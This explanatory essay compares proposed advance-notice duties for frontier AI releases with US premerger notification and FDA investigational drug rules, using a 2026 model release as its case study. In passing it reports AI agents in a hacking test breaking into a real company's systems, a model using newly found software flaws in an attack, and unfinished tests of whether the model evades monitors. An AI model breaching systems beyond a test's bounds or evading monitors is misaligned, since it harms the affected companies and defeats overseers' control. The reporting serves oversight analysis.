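# Advance Notification Duties for AI Releases, Compared with Merger, Drug and Securities Rules

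## What is an advance notification duty?

An advance notification duty requires a company to tell a public body about an action before taking it, so that the body can examine the plan and, under some laws, stop it. Companies that want to merge or to test a new drug on people have had such duties for decades. Lawmakers are now working out whether and how to apply the idea to AI developers, the companies that train AI models and decide on their release. They are mainly interested in frontier models, meaning general-purpose models near the highest capability of their time, though laws define the term differently.

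The notice is the information that the company must hand over, and the overseer is the public body that receives and examines it. Deciding when the notice is due is fairly simple for a merger, which has a closing date. It is harder for an AI model, because the model is released in steps over months and the notice could come before any of them.

### One release, from training to update

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said that after internal tests it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level in its own safety rules, in GPT-6 Astra, a model it was preparing. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the planned delay (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The US government knew about the model at least 27 days before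 launch because OpenAI chose to tell it.

Training had no clear end, because OpenAI was already training a successor when it released Astra. Earlier that summer, AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. It paused certain larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives August 28 as the date the company restarted the largest of these, less than a week before it released the current version. An overseer entitled to notice "before training" would have been notified about the successor while still reading about Astra.

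OpenAI's staff used GPT-6 Astra before anyone outside the company did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes alignment tests that could block internal use, then a period of restricted use before Astra became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, as in this case, before or without release.

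On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra met the critical threshold. Two days later, in its launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, it opened the model to "a limited set of organizations" and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers "over the coming days". Public release was therefore due within days of partner access.

The model kept changing after release. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots" to the system card. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra, so they were a new product built on a model already in use. On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

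That makes five points at which a law could require notice.

| Point of notice | What the developer knows by then | What an overseer could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing power and data; capabilities only as a forecast | Whether the run starts, and under what security |
| Before internal deployment | First test results | Staff access, isolation, monitoring |
| Before partner access | Fuller tests, draft safeguards | Who the partners are and on what terms |
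| Before public release | A nearly final model with its safeguards | Launch date, safeguards, form of release |
| After an update | Experience from real use | Whether the change stays, and what comes next |

Moving down the table, more is known about the model, but there is less room to change course. Late testing also risks leaving the final version without a proper test, as happened when GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, had been examining the model's safeguards against misuse. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with them, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Transformer complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. The institute again had limited time with Astra. It measured how well the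 model could control its written reasoning, but could not complete the tests of whether Astra evades monitors when working as an agent. An overseer needs to see a model early enough to finish testing it and late enough that the tested version is the one the developer ships, and these two needs conflict.

### Licensing, publication and incident reporting

Three other kinds of rule resemble notice closely enough to cause confusion.

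Under an advance notification duty, a company may act once it has told the overseer and any required wait has run out, unless the overseer objects. Under licensing, the company may not act until the overseer approves. The overseer can stop the action under either system, but if it does nothing, only the notifying company may go ahead.

In practice, giving notice can come close to asking permission. In June 2026 OpenAI showed the US government its launch plans and its new models' capabilities before a release. The government asked it to start smaller, and OpenAI began with a few trusted partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". Formally, OpenAI gave notice. But a company that feels unable to refuse such a request is close to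 needing permission, and it lacks the protections that a licensing statute usually provides, such as written criteria and a right of appeal.

Publication means that a company informs the public, but nobody is responsible for reviewing what it says. Astra's system card, for example, appeared on September 3, the day of the launch, so a reader who found a fault in it could complain but could not affect the decision to release. On September 9, OpenAI added text on the limits of its alignment tests, including the caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test. These revisions suggest that an overseer who reads only launch-day documents will sometimes get wrong or incomplete information.

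Incident reporting comes after something has gone wrong, so it can prevent a second accident but not the first. It gives overseers facts that no forecast can supply, but it depends on the company noticing the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened, so a reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have started a week late.

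California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies mainly on publication and incident reporting. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Six design choices

Whoever writes a notification duty has to settle six things:

- The trigger, which is the fact that brings the duty into force. It may be the value of a deal, the computing power that went into training a model, or a measured capability.
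- The recipient, which is the overseer that gets the notice.
- The contents: a form, a set of test results, or pre-release access, which lets the overseer test the model itself.
- The lead time, which runs from a complete notice to the earliest lawful date of the action.
- The power to act on the notice. Some overseers can only read it, others can ask questions, and a few can forbid the action.
- The penalty for a company that files late, files falsely or never files.

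These choices depend on one another. For instance, lead time runs from a *complete* notice, so the rule on contents determines when the period starts. An overseer who can reject an incomplete filing can therefore lengthen the wait without any change to the statutory period.

In August 2026, the Trump administration briefed some companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, but left most of the items on this list unclear. Axios listed what the companies still did not know: how to engage the government, how long a review would take, what officials hoped to learn, who would see the models, and what counted as a sufficient national risk. These questions concern recipient, lead time, contents and trigger, but not power or penalty, as one would expect with a voluntary scheme. The White House finalized the framework that month but had still not published it on September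 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not look up the answers either.

Three public bodies are often named as recipients of advance notifications. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

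By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and had voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but it had no permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). On September 29, President Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, and CAISI's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In November, the Associated Press reported in *AP sources* (2026), carried by PBS News, that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Developers deciding how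 candid to be with the center will care who else sees what they disclose.

The British institute has a different weakness, in that its access depends on companies' consent. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would not let the institute test new models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. A legal duty to notify would remove the option to refuse, at least for companies the law covers.

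### Waiting periods, tacit clearance and holds

Three devices turn lead time and power into working rules, and older regimes supply a plain example of each.

A waiting period is a lead time during which the law forbids the action. Two large supermarket chains that agree to merge in the United States must file with the government and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing the deal.

Tacit clearance is permission that a company gets when the overseer has not objected by the deadline. For example, a company that files plans with the US Food and Drug Administration for a drug's first human trial may begin the trial after 30 days if the agency has not objected.

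A hold is an order not to start an action or to stop one already under way. If an agency scientist decides on day 20 that a trial's starting dose is too high, the agency can put the trial on hold. It can also put a hold on a trial that has already started.

Tacit clearance protects companies from an overseer that never answers, but it also means that an understaffed overseer approves by default whatever it has no time to read. If such a rule had applied to Astra, the British institute's unfinished tests would have counted as approval. The current American arrangement uses none of the three devices. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners, but R&D World (2026) quotes the order's description of the review as a "voluntary framework", so no law prevents a developer from releasing the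 model in the meantime.

### Why tell anyone early?

The case for early notice is that some acts are hard to undo, so an overseer who waits for the release and watches what happens may step in too late. Merged companies close plants and combine their staff, and a court that later finds the merger unlawful has trouble separating them. Likewise, a drug regulator cannot withdraw a toxic dose that a trial volunteer has already swallowed.

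How far this holds for AI depends on the form of release. Most frontier models from American companies run on servers the developer controls, and users reach them over the internet, so the developer can withdraw them. It can also restrict use without withdrawing the model. OpenAI, for example, suspends accounts and runs a monitor on Astra that can end a conversation partway through. A developer can also release the same model on two sets of terms. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with safeguards against dangerous biology and hacking work, and released the same model as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners.

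Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once they are published, anyone who downloads them can run the model on other hardware, alter it and train the safeguards out of it. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 this way on June 16, 2026, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists an assessment of it. An assessment can warn people about such a model, but no one can recall the copies already downloaded. A notice can therefore help prevent harm only if it arrives before the weights are published.

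Withdrawing a served model only stops further use, which weakens the contrast. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack. If a criminal had obtained that result, switching Astra off would not have taken it back. OpenAI also concedes that harmful actions can occur before its monitor intervenes. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, with no release involved, so a duty triggered only by release would not have applied.

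Delay can also do irreversible harm. R&D World reported that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with an earlier Mythos model while only some 50 partner organizations had access. Each week without such a tool gives attackers more time to find such flaws first. This especially weakens the case for a long wait before partner access. The partners are often defenders, and the developer knows who they are and can cut any of them off. The case for a wait is strongest where a developer plans to publish weights, because the few weeks before release are the only chance to object.

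## How does premerger notification work, and does it deter evasion?

Mergers are also easier to stop than to reverse, which is why the United States has required advance notice of large ones since it passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) in 1976. The companies file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department (DOJ). There is now good evidence on how companies respond to this duty. Competitors seem to attempt fewer mergers when they know they must report them. But some companies arrange their deals to avoid reporting, and until 2026 the penalties for those caught were small.

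### Why Congress wanted notice before closing

Before 1976, the government could sue to undo a harmful merger, but companies did not have to tell it about one in advance. Some competitors merged quietly, hoping their businesses would be too integrated to separate by the time officials found out. These deals became known as "midnight mergers", according to *How to Get Away with Merger* in Microeconomic Insights.

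The usual example of the problem is El Paso Natural Gas, a pipeline company that bought a potential competitor, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, in 1957. The government sued that year. In 1964 the Supreme Court held the merger unlawful and ordered El Paso to give up the business without delay, but the separation did not happen until 1974, 17 years after the purchase.

The government eventually got the companies separated in that case. Often it did not, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Courts weigh fairness and practicality when they choose a remedy, and on those grounds they frequently left an unlawful merger in place because the companies had already combined. Customers were harmed during the litigation and continued to be harmed after it ended.

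### One filing, step by step

Suppose that one company agreed to buy another for $1 billion in late 2026.

Whether companies must report a merger depends mainly on the deal's value. They need not report a deal worth less than $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 Revised Thresholds and Filing Fees for HSR Filings*. The size of the companies also matters for deals somewhat above that figure, but not for the biggest ones. The FTC adjusts the threshold every year in line with gross national product, and in 2025 it was $126.4 million. The filing fee for a $1 billion deal is $275,000. Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* lists six fee levels, from $35,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.46 million for those worth $5.869 billion or more.

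Buyer and seller each file a form with data about the deal, their industry and their own businesses. They must also attach certain internal documents, mainly the studies and reports their officers or directors used to assess the deal's effects on competition and market shares. These are often the most useful part of the filing, because executives wrote them to decide whether to go ahead rather than to persuade a regulator. If a board presentation lists removing a competitor as a benefit, officials have a reason to examine the deal more closely.

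Once the filing is complete, the 30-day waiting period begins. The period is 15 days for bankruptcy sales and for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash directly for their shares. Both agencies read the filing, and they agree on which one will investigate if the deal needs it. If they see no problem, they can end the wait early at the companies' request. If they do nothing, the companies may complete the deal when the period ends. This is a weak form of tacit clearance, because the government can still sue over the merger later.

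Sometimes officials have nearly finished by day 30 but need a little longer. The buyer can then withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days, which starts a new 30-day wait without a new fee. Companies volunteer for this extra month because they hope to avoid a "second request".

A second request is a demand for more documents and data, and answering one can cost millions of dollars in legal fees, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments*. The companies may not close the deal until 30 days after both have "substantially complied", meaning that they have handed over essentially everything the agency asked for. In a cash tender offer, the wait is 10 days, counted from the buyer's compliance alone. The extended waiting period has no fixed end date because it depends largely on how fast the companies produce the material.

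Companies often sign a timing agreement with the agency, promising to wait longer than the law requires. This gives officials more time and the companies a clearer schedule. On July 23, 2026, the DOJ published a new model agreement that cuts the usual wait after compliance from 90 days to 60, according to Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request*. The new wait is still twice the statutory 30 days. Companies that choose the new process start by handing over the documents that the DOJ thinks could settle the matter. They then meet with the division's leadership within 21 days, and within another 14 days the DOJ closes the case, narrows its request or insists on full compliance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Antitrust Division Institutionalizes Quick Escalation to Front Office*.

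If the DOJ issued a second request for the $1 billion deal on day 30 and the companies took five months to comply in full, they could lawfully close on about day 210, or day 240 if they had signed the model agreement. They would spend most of that time collecting documents.

After that, the agency must persuade a federal judge to stop the companies from closing the deal. The FTC can also try a merger before its own administrative judge, but under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, it has moved to challenging mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. Agencies sometimes lose these cases. In 2025 the FTC sued to stop GTCR, an investment firm that owned a maker of medical device coatings, from buying that company's largest competitor, Surmodics. The court ruled against the FTC, although GTCR had by then agreed to sell part of its coatings business. The power to delay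 and sue is therefore weaker than the power to forbid a merger, but it gives officials considerable leverage in negotiations.

### How many deals get a close look?

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals worth about $2.5 trillion. The two agencies opened an initial investigation into roughly one in ten and issued 41 second requests. They took action against 18 mergers that year, 16 of which companies had reported under the Act. Some of these cases went to court, while companies abandoned four deals before any lawsuit and restructured another four after the DOJ raised concerns.

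The table uses the agencies' own counts. The percentages leave out deals for which the law did not allow a second request.

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Early ends to the wait, granted of requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 of 1,133 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 of 2,124 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 of 1,345 |
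| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 of 780 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 of 858 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 of 911 |

The number of filings more than doubled in 2021, but officials still had 30 days for each one. The share that drew a second request fell from 3.0% to 1.9% and then to 1.6%. This may be because the extra deals were mostly harmless or because the staff could not keep up, but the counts alone don't show which.

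The last column shows how often the agencies ended the wait early when companies asked. In 2020 they did so for three-quarters of the companies that asked, but from 2022 to 2024 they granted only 8 of almost 3,000 requests. Early termination is at the agencies' discretion, so a harmless deal that once cleared in two weeks could now take the full 30 days without any change in the law.

### The dispute over the form

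Until 2025, companies filled in largely the same form the FTC had introduced in 1978. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a much longer one, which took effect on February 10, 2025. It added 20 categories of requests, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes Down New HSR Form*, including requests for more information on the markets in which the companies compete. The agencies wanted enough information to spot a problem within the first 30 days, before they had to decide whether to make a second request.

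The FTC estimated that the new form would take 105 hours on average, up from 37 for the old one, according to Mondaq's *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC's 2025 HSR Filing Rules*. The agencies received 3,851 filings in fiscal year 2025. At that volume, the extra 68 hours per filing would add about 260,000 hours of work a year, nearly all of it on deals that never receive a second request.

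The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on February 12, 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the new form. The Act lets the FTC demand only information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger breaks the law. The judge found the FTC had exceeded that authority. He also found that the agency had not shown that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its added cost, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay*. The appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal. The old form returned, though companies may still use the new one.

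The agencies maintain that the old form is insufficient for reviewing modern mergers. In March 2026 they asked the public how to improve the new one, and in May the appeals court paused the case until December 31 so they could work on a replacement, as Gibson Dunn reported in *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026). The FTC had the power to write the form, but in the judge's view it lacked proof that each added question was worth the trouble. Such proof is hard to supply before officials have used the answers.

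### Penalties for filing late, falsely or never

A company that breaks the filing or waiting rules owes up to $53,088 for each day the violation lasts, or $19.4 million over a full year. The cap does not depend on the size of the deal, so a year-long violation could cost 14% of the price of the smallest reportable deal but less than 2% of a $1 billion one.

The agencies generally seek no penalty from a company that failed to file by mistake, if it files promptly once it notices, gives an acceptable explanation and has not broken the Act before. They received 31 such late filings in fiscal year 2025. They look for unreported deals by reading the business press and listening to competitors, customers and suppliers, but nobody knows how many reportable deals they miss.

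A buyer can also file on time but start to run the target's business before the waiting period ends, which lawyers call gun-jumping. Verdun Oil agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC's complaint, EP let Verdun and its sister company XCL take over significant parts of EP's daily operations before the deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4% of the deal's price.

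False or incomplete filings are harder to detect, because officials would have to know what is missing. The largest case concerns KKR, a private equity firm that files often because it often buys companies. The DOJ sued it in January 2025 over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. The suit alleged that KKR altered documents in its filings for eight deals, left out required documents for ten and failed to file at all for two, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). If the allegations are right, KKR tampered with the part of the filing that officials rely on most for a candid view.

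In August 2026 KKR agreed to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier penalty under the Act, though well below the maximum of over $650 million. The settlement still needed a judge's approval in September. KKR disputes the DOJ's account and has disclosed that outside law firms would reimburse the penalty, according to HedgeCo's *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). If so, the settlement may do more to make law firms careful than to make their clients careful. One very large penalty after decades of small ones also makes it hard for other companies to predict the penalty for the next violation.

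### Fixed deadlines and larger fines in Europe

The European Union also forbids companies to close a large merger before review, but it sets a timetable for the review. The European Commission has 25 working days for an initial review and, if it has serious doubts, another 90 for an in-depth investigation. The two stages total 23 weeks, although the Commission can extend both. The timetable doesn't include the weeks or months that companies usually spend discussing drafts with officials before they formally notify.

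The Commission can prohibit a merger itself, so companies that disagree have to challenge the decision in court. But if the Commission misses its deadline, the merger counts as approved, much as in the United States.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for closing a merger too early. A company with $10 billion in turnover would therefore risk a $1 billion fine, which the American daily penalty would take more than 51 years to reach. The limit for giving misleading information is 1% of turnover. That rule may soon apply to KKR, since the Commission has escalated a case over the firm's $23.7 billion purchase of NetCo in 2024. The Commission suspects that KKR gave incorrect or misleading information during the review, according to Law360's *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review*.

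### Deals that stay under the threshold

A company doesn't have to file if its deal falls below the reporting threshold, so it has no filing to falsify. In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical, which was testing a heart valve device, from Genesis MedTech and did not report the purchase. The price was $115 million, plus later payments if the device met certain milestones, and the threshold was $119.5 million. The FTC alleged that Edwards had also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis as part of the same deal, which would bring the total to at least $140 million. The day after buying JC Medical, Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve, the only other company with such a device in American trials.

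The JenaValve deal was priced at $945 million, so officials were able to review it, and a court blocked it in January 2026. But Edwards already owned JC Medical. Edwards later agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, though both denied wrongdoing.

The case relied on a rule against avoidance, under which officials look at the substance of a deal and ignore steps taken only to avoid filing. Companies have tested that rule for decades. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes a 1987 example in which the British construction group Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, a company it planned to take over, when the filing threshold was $15 million.

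Statistical evidence suggests that such cases are not isolated. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Finance*, found about 40% more deals just below the notification threshold than would be expected if the number of deals changed smoothly with price. A preference for round prices is unlikely to explain the excess, because the FTC changes the threshold almost every year. Many of these deals involved privately owned targets and contracts that left room to assign a lower price, for example by making part of the payment depend on later results, as with the milestone payments in the JC Medical deal, or by giving the target's managers well-paid jobs. Any numerical threshold, including one based on the computing power used to train an AI model, gives companies a similar incentive to keep the reported figure just below it.

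A drug company has a particular reason to avoid antitrust review if it plans to buy a smaller firm with a competing drug in development and then drop the project, which economists call a killer acquisition. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma tested whether this happens by following the development of more than 35,000 drug projects. Acquired projects were less likely to continue when they overlapped with the buyer's own products, and the gap was larger when the buyer faced little competition. They conservatively estimated that about 6% of the acquisitions in the sample were killer acquisitions, and found that these deals fell disproportionately just below the threshold for antitrust review. Scientific reasons for dropping a project would not explain why the price was so often just low enough to avoid review.

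*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) examines what happened when Congress raised the reporting threshold, rather than how companies worked around it. A law passed in 2000 raised the minimum reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million from early 2001, exempting many mergers. Wollmann compared these newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. He also separated mergers between competitors from all others. This second comparison makes the result persuasive because if a booming economy had caused more small mergers, both kinds should have increased, whereas only competitors had much to fear from an antitrust review.

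Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply compared with other mergers. Wollmann attributes nearly all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) puts the effect at more than $50 billion of American output that became more concentrated over ten years. The old threshold had therefore been deterring mergers that the agencies never had to challenge, so the 41 second requests in the 2025 figures understate the Act's effect.

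Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, criticized the study because more mergers between competitors need not mean higher prices or worse products. Two firms in the same industry may, for instance, serve different towns. Later research on kidney dialysis clinics, where patients depend on a nearby provider, partly addresses this criticism. Exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care. Microeconomic Insights reports an estimate that requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Among hospital mergers, however, average price rises did not detectably differ between reported and unreported deals. The evidence that notice discourages mergers between competitors is therefore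 stronger than the evidence that it keeps prices down.

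## What must drug developers report before a trial, and do they comply?

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days while the agency decides whether to object. The FDA can stop a trial with a phone call, whereas the antitrust agencies usually need a court order to stop a merger.

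US law also requires companies to register most trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post the results there. Registration lets doctors, patients and other researchers know that a trial exists, whereas the IND is confidential and exists mainly to protect the people in the trial. Companies have a strong reason to file INDs because they will have to show the FDA their trials when they seek approval to sell the drug. They are much less reliable about posting results. Results are missing for about 30% of the trials that probably should have them, and as of July 2026 the FDA's public list of enforcement actions showed no fines.

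### What an IND contains

The sponsor is the company or researcher responsible for a trial. It sends the FDA a file with ten parts, which *The basics of preclinical drug development for neurodegenerative disease indications* lists. Most of the substance is in four of them:

- Animal and laboratory data, which show what the drug does in the body and at what dose it starts to cause harm.
- Manufacturing data on the drug's ingredients, impurities and stability. A well-designed drug can still injure people if a batch contains something toxic.
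- The protocol, or plan for the trial, which says who can take part, what doses they will get and what the researchers will measure.
- The investigator's brochure, which summarizes the drug's known effects and risks for the doctors running the trial.

The brochure tells doctors what to watch for and sets the baseline for later reports to the FDA, because a side effect counts as "unexpected" only if the brochure doesn't list it. AI has no settled counterpart to this document.

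FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 2* explains that a sponsor's first filing only has to cover the study or studies due to start when the 30 days end. The sponsor adds later trials to the same IND as it plans them.

### The 30-day wait

A sponsor has tacit FDA clearance if the agency doesn't impose a hold within 30 calendar days, as Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) explains. The trial also needs explicit approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US.

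The FDA's drug center received 1,960 INDs in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*, which leaves out a few categories. Companies reported a similar number of mergers, 2,006, in fiscal year 2025, and the initial wait is the same length. But the FDA objects more often. In fiscal year 2013, the latest year with a detailed breakdown, the drug center received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. The antitrust agencies make a second request in 2% or 3% of eligible deals. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason for the holds, and more than half of the INDs on hold became active within a year.

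### When the FDA can impose a hold

The grounds for a hold depend on the stage of testing. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small number of people, mainly to learn about safety and dosage. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives these grounds for holding a phase 1 trial:

- Participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The doctors running the trial are not qualified to run it.
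- The investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or seriously incomplete.
- The IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, but the trial shuts out patients who could have children because of a risk to their fertility or offspring.

In phases 2 and 3, which test whether the drug works in larger groups, the FDA can also object if the trial's design clearly cannot answer its research question.

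The rule on missing information gives the FDA much of its power. The sponsor has to supply enough evidence to judge a drug's danger, so the agency doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, from an archived staff handbook, says the drug center uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study avoids unreasonable risk.

Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor. If that fails, the head of the review division can impose a hold by phone, and the agency must explain it in writing within 30 days. The sponsor must then answer every problem in the letter, and the FDA has 30 days to review a complete answer. The trial may not start until the FDA says it has lifted the hold, so a hold in effect replaces clearance by silence with a licensing requirement.

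Suppose the FDA imposed a hold on day 28 and sent its letter on day 45. If the sponsor took 60 days to run another animal study and reply, the FDA's answer would be due by day 135. If the agency still wasn't satisfied, the hold would continue.

If the FDA places a hold on a trial already under way, the sponsor must stop recruiting and generally take current patients off the drug, unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety. A hold can be partial, such as stopping one high-dose group while the rest of the trial continues. In more serious cases, the FDA can terminate the IND, which ends every trial under it. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the agency generally tries informal talks or a hold first.

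A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, and occasionally one sues. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued in November 2019 over holds on an eye treatment, complaining that the FDA had given neither advance warning nor a reasoned explanation. The agency lifted the hold in January 2020.

### Why hold rates vary so much

The share of INDs on hold can change a lot while the legal grounds stay the same. At the FDA's center for biologics, which include vaccines and gene therapies, the hold rate fell from 26% in fiscal year 2021 to 22%, then 13%, and then 8.4% in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2024, according to RAPS's *Convergence* (2024). A senior official there credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new procedures for imposing holds and better staff training. At the FDA's separate center for drugs, the number of holds had risen from 234 in 2018 to 380 in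 fiscal year 2022, 121 of them partial.

Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's biologics center, gave several reasons for the many holds on cell and gene therapies, including inexperienced sponsors, missing information and his staff's workload. When a regulator's silence counts as clearance, understaffing normally leads to approval by default. But a busy FDA reviewer can impose a hold to gain time, so understaffing may delay trials instead.

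Some people in the industry suspect this happens. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on day 29, and that some trials never come off hold even after several rounds of questions. He also complained that reviewers now ask early whether a drug works, a question they used to leave until phase 3. He represents companies that face these questions, and the hold counts don't show how many holds came from late questions.

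Fear of a hold also affects what sponsors submit. Mikhail, the acting director of the FDA's biologics center, writes in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that unclear requirements lead sponsors to submit more data than the agency needs. In a 2026 announcement, the FDA estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the manufacturing data that a first trial requires. If so, unclear rules about what to submit delay trials far more than the 30-day wait does.

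The FDA is now trying to move some of the review earlier. In a pilot program that took applications until October 30, 2026, a hospital, university or research company helps sponsors prepare the IND, and the FDA comments on each part as it becomes ready. The 30 days start only when the last part arrives. Wicks (2026) points out in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the pilot mainly changes what happens before that point, and asks how far sponsors can rely on the early feedback, since such advice is generally not binding.

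Another concern is whether the outside advisers would be independent. In its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), FDA says it expects sponsors to pay the advisers directly once the pilot ends, and asks how they can stay objective. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that studies medical products, accepted that such partnerships could improve filings but opposed the pilot as proposed.

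American officials worry about losing clinical trials to countries with faster start times. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services, cites Australia, where trials can begin within 70 days of a final protocol. Under Australia's notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews the trial and the sponsor notifies the national regulator. This saves time but leaves the committee to judge the safety data.

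### Changes and safety reports during a trial

A sponsor can start a new study under an existing IND without another 30-day wait once it has sent the FDA the protocol and an ethics committee has approved it. The same applies to changes that significantly affect participants' safety or, in later phases, the scope or scientific quality of the study. If participants are in immediate danger, the sponsor can make the change first and tell the FDA afterward. The compulsory wait therefore comes only once, before the first human dose, when the sponsor knows least about the drug's effects on people.

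The FDA relies on safety reports to catch risks it could not see earlier. A sponsor has 15 calendar days to report a side effect that is serious, unexpected and reasonably likely to have come from the drug, or 7 days if the side effect is fatal or life-threatening. The 7 days start when the sponsor first receives the information, so it has to report before it fully understands what happened.

Sponsors tend to report too much. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow et al., 2016) examined 160 expedited safety reports from cancer drug trials and judged only 22 informative. A cancer patient may have a heart attack for many reasons, and a sponsor that isn't sure whether to blame the drug is safer reporting it. But FDA staff then have to search through many uninformative reports to find the few that matter.

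### Marketing approval is a separate decision

An IND lets a sponsor test a drug but not sell it. To sell the drug, the sponsor must apply again after its trials, with evidence that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within about 12 months of receiving the application, or 8 months for priority drugs, including a two-month check that the application is complete. The sponsor cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. Proposals for an agency that approves AI models usually borrow from this stage, while an advance notification duty is more like the IND.

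### A trial that met the rules and injured six people

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. It set off a violent immune reaction, and all six suffered multiple organ failure, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006). They survived, though *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody research, says some had permanent injuries.

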